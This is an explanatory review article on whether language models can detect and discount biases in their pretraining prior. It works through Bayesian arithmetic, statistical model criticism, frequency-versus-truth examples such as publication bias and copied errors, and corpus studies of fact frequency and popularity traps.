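# Can language models recognize that their pretraining distribution is a biased prior?

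## What a pretraining prior is and what recognizing its bias would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a huge collection of text well. The model's prior is what it expects before it sees the evidence in a particular prompt, and it comes mostly from the pretraining text. The people who wrote that text repeated some claims far more often than the evidence for them warrants. A model that recognized this would treat some of its expectations as suspect because of how its training text came together, and would rely on them less.

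### From predicting text to having expectations

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens, three of them pieces of the last word. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely.

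The size of the nudge depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real text. Suppose that a certain sentence opening occurs a thousand times in the collection, and that 900 writers finish it one way and 100 another. If nothing else in the text separates the two groups, a model that gives the common ending probability q pays an average penalty of

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q),

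which is smallest at q = 0.9. Truth appears nowhere in this formula. If the 900 writers are wrong, the best q is still 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accordingly list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of model error: a model that fits the distribution of its training text well can reproduce the mistakes in it.

Language models start by learning how common each token is. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that Pythia, a family of models with snapshots saved during training, encodes these frequencies within a few thousand training steps. Predicting text well requires much more. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model can continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned how to multiply. The same pressure to predict text well that makes a model reproduce a popular error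 also makes it learn arithmetic, chess and a great many facts, which is why the prior is worth keeping.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, by training it further on dialogues and reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. This has mixed effects on the prior. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after this stage and found that factual knowledge stays in the same places inside the network, though post-training adapts how the network represents it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also introduce new leanings. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four models that had learned from example replies on 4,442 groups of opinion questions, and found a bias toward one answer in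 36% to 78% of the groups, depending on the model. Only about a quarter of these biases survived a reframing of the question, so a single phrasing is weak evidence about what a model's prior contains.

All of this sits in the weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The prompt is a separate source of information. A user can paste in a document or a few solved examples, and the model will use them in its answer without any change to its weights, which Chang and Bergen describe as in-context learning. The two sources can conflict. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. In a related test, where the model had to tell two similar scientists apart,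 many of the wrong answers came from models that gave the deciding facts correctly when asked for them alone. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency in pretraining, since text about short distances often goes with walking. That explanation rests on a mathematical model of how the two cues compete, and the wrong answers are consistent with it but do not establish it.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

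Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move an expectation. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The posterior is what one should expect after seeing the evidence.

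Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. The prompt then supplies evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1/10. The posterior odds are 19 × 1/10 = 1.9, which is a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%. If the 95% was based on good evidence, the model should still think the claim more likely true than false despite this strong evidence against it, even though an observer might call that stubborn.

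Now suppose that mere repetition produced the 95%, and that a fair reading of the evidence would have started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The posterior odds are then 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, and 0.1/1.1 is about 9%. The evidence in the prompt is the same, and so is the arithmetic. The whole gap between 66% and 9% comes from the starting point, and no amount of skill at weighing the new evidence would close it. To get to 9% the model would need to take into account how it came by its 19 to 1. (Repetition is seldom worth nothing at all, and how much a further copy of a claim should count depends on how independent its source is.)

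It also follows that a researcher who watches a model stop at 66% cannot tell from that alone whether it has reasoned well.

Researchers can try to measure a model's prior. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) treat a model's answer as the sum of a prior, a contribution from the prompt, and noise. They can add these terms because taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. To isolate the prior, they made the prompt uninformative. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted each letter to encode the message. There was no message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each model favored some shifts over others. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favored a single shift, and Cheng and colleagues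 suggest this may be because the Caesar cipher, which shifts letters by three, is so well known.

They use "prior" to summarize how the model behaves and do not claim that anything inside it carries out Bayesian inference. This limited sense is enough for asking whether the prior is biased. But their experiments cover only prompts that carry no evidence either way, so they have not yet tested their method's assumption that real evidence simply adds to the prior.

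### Why frequency in text departs from truth

How often a claim appears in text is usually a fair guide to whether it is true. For example, far more texts correctly place the Eiffel Tower in Paris than place it anywhere else. But frequency can be misleading in at least four ordinary ways.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to a scanning error that joined words from neighboring columns in papers from the 1950s. The term later appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers. When Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT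 did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Each time a person or model repeats the phrase, it becomes more common, but this adds no evidence that such a technique exists.

Fashion and newsworthiness can make text a poor guide to how often things happen, even when every sentence is true. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of those deaths but 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. A model trained only on accurate reports from these outlets could still badly misjudge what kills people if it assumed that causes mentioned more often kill more often.

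Old texts outnumber new ones. If a town's mayor leaves office after twelve years, nearly every text that names the mayor will name the wrong person for a long time afterward, even though those texts were true when they appeared.

Some results are never published. Drug companies must report all their later-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved, so *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) could compare the agency's files with the journals. Of the trials of older antidepressants that the FDA did not judge positive, only 11% were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. The rest were unpublished or were published in a form that conflicted with the agency's finding, for instance as a success. For drugs approved from 2008 to 2013, 47% of such trials were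 published with a matching conclusion, compared with 100% of positive trials. Both groups of drugs looked more effective in the journals than in the full record, but the difference was about half as large for the newer drugs.

The journal articles contain no trace of the missing antidepressant trials, but a language model may well have trained on both those articles and the analysis by Turner and colleagues. It would then have the information it needs to lower its estimate of how well antidepressants work, though it might not use that information.

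The remedies also differ. Counting sources instead of sentences helps correct for copies, considering dates helps with stale text, and lowering an estimate slightly helps account for unpublished trials. A general instruction to be skeptical doesn't adequately cover any of these.

### The working sense of "belief"

Saying that a model holds a claim at 95% credits it with something like a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) asks whether anything inside a model represents the world, or whether the model only predicts text reliably, regardless of what the text means. This matters for bias because a belief is defective if it is false, but a model that accurately predicts the false things people write has still predicted correctly.

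The evidence on biased priors does not require an answer to that question. As a working definition, a belief is a claim that a model asserts, reasons from and defends consistently across many kinds of question. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) draws on a looser behavioral definition by Schwitzgebel, under which consistent answers to direct questions are enough. The working definition is closer to the approach in *Believe It or Not* (2025), where Slocum, Minder and colleagues check whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise argues that coherence alone is too weak a test for finding beliefs inside a model, because many internal patterns will pass it, and adds accuracy and use as criteria.

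The stricter sense is useful when different tests of a model's beliefs disagree. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the real inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A researcher who had run only one of these tests would have reported either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on the test.

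Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three indicators of how strongly a model believes its answer: the probability it gives the answer, the confidence it states in words, and signs such as hedging. These can disagree. They call a model calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse.

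Good calibration does not show that a model recognizes the bias in its pretraining prior, because calibration is measured across a whole set of answers. A model could be right about 95% of the claims it holds with 95% confidence, while its errors cluster among claims that are overrepresented in its training data because they were widely copied or fashionable. Its calibration score would be excellent, but would not show which beliefs to distrust.

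### Four abilities

"Recognizing that the prior is biased" can mean several things, and different experiments bear on each:

1. Yielding to evidence. The model changes its answer when the prompt contains information that contradicts what it expects.
2. Discounting on instruction. The model gives its prior less weight when a user tells it to.
3. Naming suspect beliefs. The model can say which of its own beliefs are suspect, and why.
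4. Unprompted correction. With no hint from anyone, the model discounts the right beliefs by about the right amount, in cases unlike those it trained on.

A model can change its answer in response to evidence without evaluating its prior. In the worked example, the evidence causes the fall from 95% to 66%, while the prior keeps its full weight. A model might also change its answer because it accepts whatever the prompt contains, true or false, which is closer to gullibility than to doubt about its prior.

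A model that discounts its prior on instruction does give it less weight, but the user has already identified the problem. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 tasks such as decoding a word letter by letter. In one case the model worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield", which begins with a more common token. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompts improved performance on some of the tasks. Because that instruction identifies the prior as unreliable for the task at hand, a model could follow it every time without knowing which of its other expectations to discount.

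A fluent account of which beliefs are suspect would also be weak evidence that a model recognizes its bias. People have written at length about publication bias, sensational news and the failings of internet text, and that writing is in the training data too. A model can reproduce these criticisms, and its answers about antidepressants may not change. The gravity model, similarly, could identify a claim as false in one setting and still use it in calculations in another.

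Training might also teach a model to correct for the bias without being able to describe how it does so, much as people apply grammatical rules they cannot state.

Unprompted correction is the most demanding of the four because a model can fail by correcting too much or too little. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model that hedges on every reply gives its users no useful signal. A model that lowered its confidence in every belief equally would have the same fault. In the worked example, the model has to end near 66% if the 95% came from evidence and near 9% if it came from repetition, and the prompt doesn't indicate which is true.

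## Theory: whether a text predictor can doubt its text

The simplest argument that a language model cannot doubt its training text is that its training loss is lowest when it predicts a common mistake exactly as often as writers make it. A model that doubted the mistake and predicted it less often would fit the text worse, so training would remove the doubt from its predictions. A more general argument is that a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule changes its expectations only by combining them with evidence, so it never discards the ones it started with.

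The opposing argument is that text comes from writers, who differ in how much they know and in whom they copy. A model that tracks these differences predicts text better, and it could use the same knowledge to work out that a popular claim has little evidence behind it.

### Why Bayes' rule cannot reject its own prior

Statisticians have stated the general argument precisely. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, separates two jobs that he calls estimation and criticism, a split he had introduced in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A statistical model rests on assumptions A. They include a prior over some unknown quantity θ and a rule for how probable each possible set of data y is, given θ. The joint probability of the data and the unknown quantity then splits into two factors:

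p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A)

The factor p(θ | y, A) is the posterior, which is used to estimate θ. It is conditional on A, so it carries no information about whether A is any good. Criticism uses p(y | A), the probability of the data under the assumptions. The statistician can compute this for every possible outcome before collecting any data. If the observed outcome is among the least probable, that is a reason to doubt the assumptions, including the prior.

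In Box's example, a statistician expects a success rate of 20%, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, since outcomes at least that improbable have a combined probability of 0.42, but for eight successes that probability is only 0.0013. Bayes' rule produces an answer in both cases. After eight successes, the expected rate becomes (4 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 40%, which is far from both the 20% expected and the 80% observed, yet the calculation gives no sign of a problem. If the prior were concentrated tightly enough around 20%, the posterior would stay near 20% whatever the results.

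One reply is to list several rival sets of assumptions and use Bayes' rule to choose among them. Box imagines three sets, which end up with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. But if a fourth set that nobody thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, including it would cut the 0.998 to just under 0.001.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens to a Bayesian reasoner whose prior leaves out the truth. After n observations, the weight on a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

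p(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where d(θ) measures how far the predictions of θ are from the real source of the data, and d* is the smallest such distance that the prior allows. As n grows, the reasoner becomes more and more certain of the best approximation it has, which may be a poor one. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero keeps it forever. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve this, because someone would still have to say how probable the data are if none of the above is true. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the check has to come from outside, from a scientist who compares the model's predictions with data and is free to replace the model.

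For a language model, such a check also needs data that does not depend on the makeup of the training text, such as measurements or the results of running programs, to expose errors in that text. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would pass every comparison with it, however many errors it contained.

However, this argument limits only what updating alone can do, and a system can do more than update. A statistician alternates between making estimates and checking the assumptions behind them. A language model that writes out its reasoning could in principle do the same, by estimating how surprising the evidence in the prompt would be if its expectations were right. The argument also applies only to possibilities that the prior leaves out. If the prior allows for documents that copy one another, ordinary updating can overturn a claim that many documents repeat.

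### Ninety copies and ten dissenters

Suppose a collection contains 100 documents about a yes-or-no claim. Ninety assert the claim, but all of them copy a single source. The other ten deny it, and each has its own source. Every source is right 70% of the time, and the claim's prior probability is 50%.

A reasoner who treats each document as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, for each document in favor of the claim and divides them by 7/3 for each document against it. The resulting odds are (7/3)⁹⁰ ÷ (7/3)¹⁰ = (7/3)⁸⁰, or roughly 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 in favor. A reasoner who counts origins instead of documents has one origin in favor and ten against, so the odds are (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, against the claim.

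Usually nobody says which documents are copies. But suppose the ninety share some odd wording, and the reasoner gives a one-in-a-million chance that they have a common origin. Even if the claim is true, the chance that ninety independent sources, each wrong 30% of the time, would all get it right is 0.7⁹⁰, or about 1 in 87 trillion. Copying explains the agreement so much better that the final odds are still about 2,050 to 1 against the claim. A reasoner who gave copying a probability of exactly zero would stay at odds of (7/3)⁸⁰ to 1 in favor. So the reasoner can escape the popular error without rejecting its prior, as long as that prior gives some probability to copying.

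Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning where documents come from, since a document that copies a source will repeat that source's other mistakes. It doesn't reward the model for asserting the better-supported answer. If the model can't tell where a document in this collection came from, the best prediction for how it continues is still the popular claim, with a probability of 90%. A model could therefore have all the information it needs to discount the ninety documents and still repeat their claim.

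### Inferring the source from the prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offered an early account of how a model might use such information. In this account, each training document has a hidden concept that governs how it continues. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict text, the model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and it does the same with a prompt:

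p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then continues "Marie Curie was", the examples raise the probability of the name-to-nationality pattern, and the model answers "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of artificial text, predictions approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, if the right pattern is distinct enough from the others.

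The proof also assumes that the right concept was in the training distribution. When Xie and colleagues trained small models on documents generated from five concepts, the models learned from examples of those concepts but failed on prompts from new ones. This is the same limit that Gelman and Shalizi described. A prompt could lead such a model to treat a text as the work of a careless copyist only if the model had learned that careless copyists exist.

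Later tests cast doubt on whether large models work this way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for a property that any Bayesian reasoner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model sees results for 50 patients in a drug trial and then invents results for the other 50. It has learned nothing new, so on average its prediction for patient 100 should match its prediction for patient 51. In simple artificial tasks, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed on short runs of invented data, but their predictions drifted on longer ones in some settings. Those models are now old, but if the result holds more widely, a proof about ideal Bayesian reasoners does not strictly apply to real models. Even then, the drift would not show that a model can doubt its prior for a good reason, because changing its predictions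 in response to its own inventions is a mistake.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of hidden sources to truth. They suggested that reliable writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that models learn to represent these writers as a group, a "truthful persona". They finetuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions, as judged by human graders, rose from 32% to 58%. Finetuning on false answers cut the share to 7%. Because the facts in the training questions could not help the model answer the test questions, Joshi and colleagues concluded that finetuning had changed which persona the model adopted.

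One other possible explanation, as they point out, is that the model simply learned to say "no" more, which is often the right answer because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, the same finetuning raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations from labeled writers. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. When some writers were reliable across all the operators, the model correctly predicted how a new reliable writer would use an operator it had never seen that writer use. When each writer was reliable on a different mix of operators, the model instead gave false answers for the most reliable of the new writers.

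However, Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning to call true, and nothing in the equations marks the chosen one. The model learned which writers belong together, but that isn't enough to tell which group is right. To learn this from text, a model would need another clue, such as reports of whose predictions came true. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fact-checking websites might provide one.

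Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favors correct answers even when the text has no writers behind it. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability, measured against all the errors that could have appeared. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%. Comparing it with only the one error that did appear gives a misleadingly high 78%, because a model that spreads its probability over many possible errors leaves little for any one of them. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. It fell short of 50% because the false solutions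 were slightly shorter, so the models had no preference for the truth.

Models did prefer the truth to one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also designed two experiments to show that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but both failed. Still, the main result suggests that training on contradictory text won't correct popular errors by itself, because a widely copied mistake is about as consistent as an error can be.

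### Replacing the prior with one that people can read

If a network can't be relied on to criticize its own prior, people might supply a better one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this in 2020, called "learning the prior." "Prior" here has a slightly different meaning, a network's tendency to extend patterns in one way instead of another. That tendency depends on technical details of training, and nobody chose it for being reasonable.

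Suppose there is a large set of past questions with known answers, and a set of new questions that differ from them. Normally, developers would train a network on the past questions and hope that it generalizes well. Christiano instead proposed searching for a text Z, containing background assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates. People judge how plausible Z is in itself, which gives Prior(Z). They also say how they would answer various questions if they took Z as true, and a network f learns to imitate those answers. The search then looks for the Z with the highest value of

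log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the past questions x and their answers y. Finally, people use the winning Z to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The step from old questions to new ones then depends on human judgment and on assumptions that people can read. In the example of the 100 documents, Z might state that ninety of them have a common origin, and anyone who disagreed could say so.

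Critics asked whether this only moves the problem, since a network that imitates people also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that the network would learn from a random sample of the questions it had to answer, a setting in which networks do well on average. He accepted that this gives no protection against failures too rare to appear in the sample. A more serious difficulty is that, to compete with a large network, Z would need to contain roughly as much information as the network's weights, far more than anyone could read. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help people by debating what parts of Z imply, but people would then need some reason to trust those systems.

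Another objection is that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are before seeing evidence. This matters a great deal for popular errors, because the people judging Z will have read many of the newspapers and journals the model was trained on.

### A formal account of frequency shortcuts

Hu and colleagues, who gave the example of walking to the car wash, build on Xie and colleagues to describe how frequencies in the training text could produce such mistakes. They call a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of problem it is a key. "50 meters" and "car wash" are both keys. A key calls up a task, such as choosing how to travel by distance. If c(k) is the number of times key k occurs in the training text, and c(t, k) is the number of times task t occurs with it, the prior for the pair is

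π(k, t) = [c(k) / total for all keys] × [c(t, k) / total for all tasks with k].

Their main theorem compares a correct pair with a shortcut pair. Under its assumptions, the odds that the model gives the shortcut answer are at least roughly the ratio of the shortcut pair's prior to the correct pair's, multiplied by the same ratio for how confidently each pair leads to its answer. If the shortcut pair is 20 times as common and the confidence is equal, the model favors walking, the shortcut answer, by at least roughly 20 to 1.

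This result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that, once the prompt has brought up the two keys, nothing else in it changes their relative probability. This comes close to assuming that the prior determines the answer. If the rest of the prompt favored the car wash by 50 to 1, the model would favor driving by 2.5 to 1. Hu and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the prompt can shift the odds up to some limit. A large enough advantage in frequency then still guarantees that the model will favor the shortcut.

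A further theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability γ higher than the right one, and an ideal reasoner gives the right answer a probability γ* higher than the wrong one, their probabilities for some set of answers must differ by at least (γ + γ*)/2.

To test the account, Hu and colleagues asked models 2,925 questions in which a single fact distinguished two similar scientists. When the prompt gave only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Extra reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and most models made no errors. So information in the prompt can greatly change the outcome, contrary to the strict assumption.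 But on 500 everyday questions like the car wash one, where the prompt states the deciding fact, error rates still ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether models just choose the more famous scientist, measuring fame by the length, views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The models were wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, was wrong 17% of the time in those cases and 34% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut lies in specific associations, for instance between a person and a prize. That may be right, but they had no access to the models' training text, so they could not count these associations, which is the central measurement their theory needs.

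### What experiments could check

The calculation with 100 documents suggests a test. Researchers could train models on collections in which ninety documents support a claim and ten oppose it, varying only how many original sources the ninety come from. A model that weighs sources should side with the ninety if each has its own source, but with the ten if all ninety trace back to one. If training teaches a model only to match its text, the model should give the popular answer in both cases.

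The argument from Bayes' rule predicts a more specific pattern. A model that does not consider that the documents might be copies should need dozens more dissenting documents to change its answer. One sentence pointing out the copying should change the answer at once, which would show that the model could reason about copies but had not done so.

If models have a truthful persona, training one to be accurate about medicine should also make it more accurate about history. This effect should disappear in models whose training text contains no recognizable group of reliable writers. Krestnikov's results suggest the effect will be weakest for errors that otherwise reliable writers repeat consistently.

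Learning the prior would have to outperform an ordinary network on questions unlike the past ones, using a Z that people had actually examined.

Testing Hu and colleagues' account requires a model whose training text is public. Researchers could then count the keys and tasks, predict which questions the model will get wrong, and measure how much evidence in the prompt offsets a given ratio of counts. If errors did not become more common as the ratio grew, frequency would be the wrong explanation.

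## Corpus studies: how far repetition settles what a model asserts

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and compare the count with the model's answers. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that models learn common facts much more readily than rare ones. TruthfulQA, the 2021 test of common misconceptions, showed that models also repeat popular falsehoods. More recent studies track how models learn individual facts during training.

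### Facts counted in the training text

Much of this work uses OLMo, a family of models whose training text and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model answered correctly. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens of training but strong by 125 billion.

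Frequency is a weaker predictor of whether a model will recall an individual fact. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would recall any fact above a certain frequency, and chose the best cutoff for each language. In English the cutoff was 108 documents, and 82% of the predictions were right. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting "recalled" every time would have done almost as well. In Spanish only 60% of the predictions were right. Some facts were rare in other languages, but the model still recalled them, mainly because they were common in English.

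In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia and counted mentions more carefully by labeling which person, place or thing each passage refers to, even when the passage only calls it "the team". The number of passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer predicted recall better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of fame. Frequent facts were also harder to override from the prompt. Yet the largest model forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times in training and learned others that appeared ten times or fewer.

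Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a simple linear formula could turn the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. In a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, such formulas worked consistently for a type of fact once its subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, compared with about 4,000 in a smaller version. Merullo and colleagues could use measurements like these to estimate how often a term had appeared in pretraining, even for a model trained on different text.

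So the weights contain a rough record of how often something appeared in the training data, which would be useful for discounting repeated claims. However, a separate statistical program had to extract that record, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model uses it this way. The number of appearances also isn't enough to determine how many came from independent sources.

A more basic limit of these correlations is that the facts in all three studies are true, and frequent claims are often true. A model that weighed its sources perfectly would also do best on well-documented facts, so a correlation of 0.93 is consistent with both a model that repeats the majority and one that judges the evidence. Telling them apart requires cases in which the popular answer is wrong.

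*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases on checkpoints of OLMo 3. The prompts gave examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between answering by what sounds true and answering by what is true, so more pretraining did not steadily make it better at rejecting misconceptions. The training text was in random order, so the relative frequency of claims in the text seen so far must have stayed nearly the same between neighboring checkpoints. Frequency alone therefore doesn't explain the switches. Wen and colleagues think that shallow ways of answering compete with general ones for limited space in the network.

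### When every wrong answer is more famous

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models choose popular answers over correct ones in multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions from four existing collections, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and scored every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They made several versions of each question with the same right answer. The three wrong options are all more popular than the right one in the "popular trap" version, and all less popular in a reverse version. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less-viewed Marie de' Medici.

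Abdallah and colleagues tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option. In the popular trap, the correlation ranged from −0.76 for Microsoft's Phi models to −0.95 for Falcon, with Llama at −0.83 and DeepSeek at −0.93. In the reverse version, it averaged +0.19.

These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. In the trap, every mistake is a choice of a more popular option, whatever caused the mistake. Suppose, as a simplification, that every wrong choice in the whole test is more popular than every right choice, with no ties. The correlation then depends only on the model's accuracy a, and equals

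−√(3a(1 − a)).

A model that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time and get a correlation of −0.75, about the same as Phi's. The 22 models averaged 43.8% in the trap, which gives −0.86, and their actual average was −0.88.

Accuracy is more informative, and it barely changed. The models averaged 42.5% when the wrong options were chosen at random, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. About 29% of the mistakes in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version, but since average accuracy was nearly equal, the models must have got a similar number right in the trap and wrong in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well. That could hide a real tendency to choose famous answers, but the experiment can't separate the two.

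Some commercial models did lose accuracy in the trap. On 874 questions from one of the collections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% in the trap, and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. A bias toward famous options would produce these results, though both models date from 2025.

In another version, the right answer was "None of the above," and the wrong options were one very popular answer and two obscure ones. Models chose the right answer only 11% of the time and the popular one 34% of the time. If they had spread their wrong choices evenly, each wrong option would have received about 30%. So most of this failure comes from models avoiding "None of the above," and only a little from a preference for the popular answer.

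Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that estimates how much popularity is influencing an answer, lowers the probabilities of popular options accordingly, and reduces the model's confidence. Average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 75.8% in the trap and from 43.3% to 45.8% in the reverse version. The larger gain is hard to interpret, because a rule that always chose the least popular option would score 100% in the trap. The correction also depends on Wikipedia data and a sample of questions with known answers, so it doesn't come from the model's own doubt. A warning in the prompt that popular options may be wrong raised one Llama model's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered a Qwen model's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

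Fame is also an imperfect stand-in for frequency. Marguerite of Valois may appear in many texts, but few of them may name her as the answer to that question.

### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

A researcher who trains a model from scratch can decide exactly how often each answer appears. Krestnikov did this in the experiments described earlier, which used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The errors were random in one collection, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

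His measure sets the correct solution against every wrong one that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

A model that matches the training frequencies gives correct solutions a share of exactly 50%, because half of the training solutions are correct. Errors make up the other half, whether the model puts that half entirely on the one error that appeared or spreads it over all n errors.

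Comparing the correct solution with only one error can be very misleading. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over 12 possible errors, about the average number in this experiment. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution beats any one of them by 12 to 1, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

| Model size (weights) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
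|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

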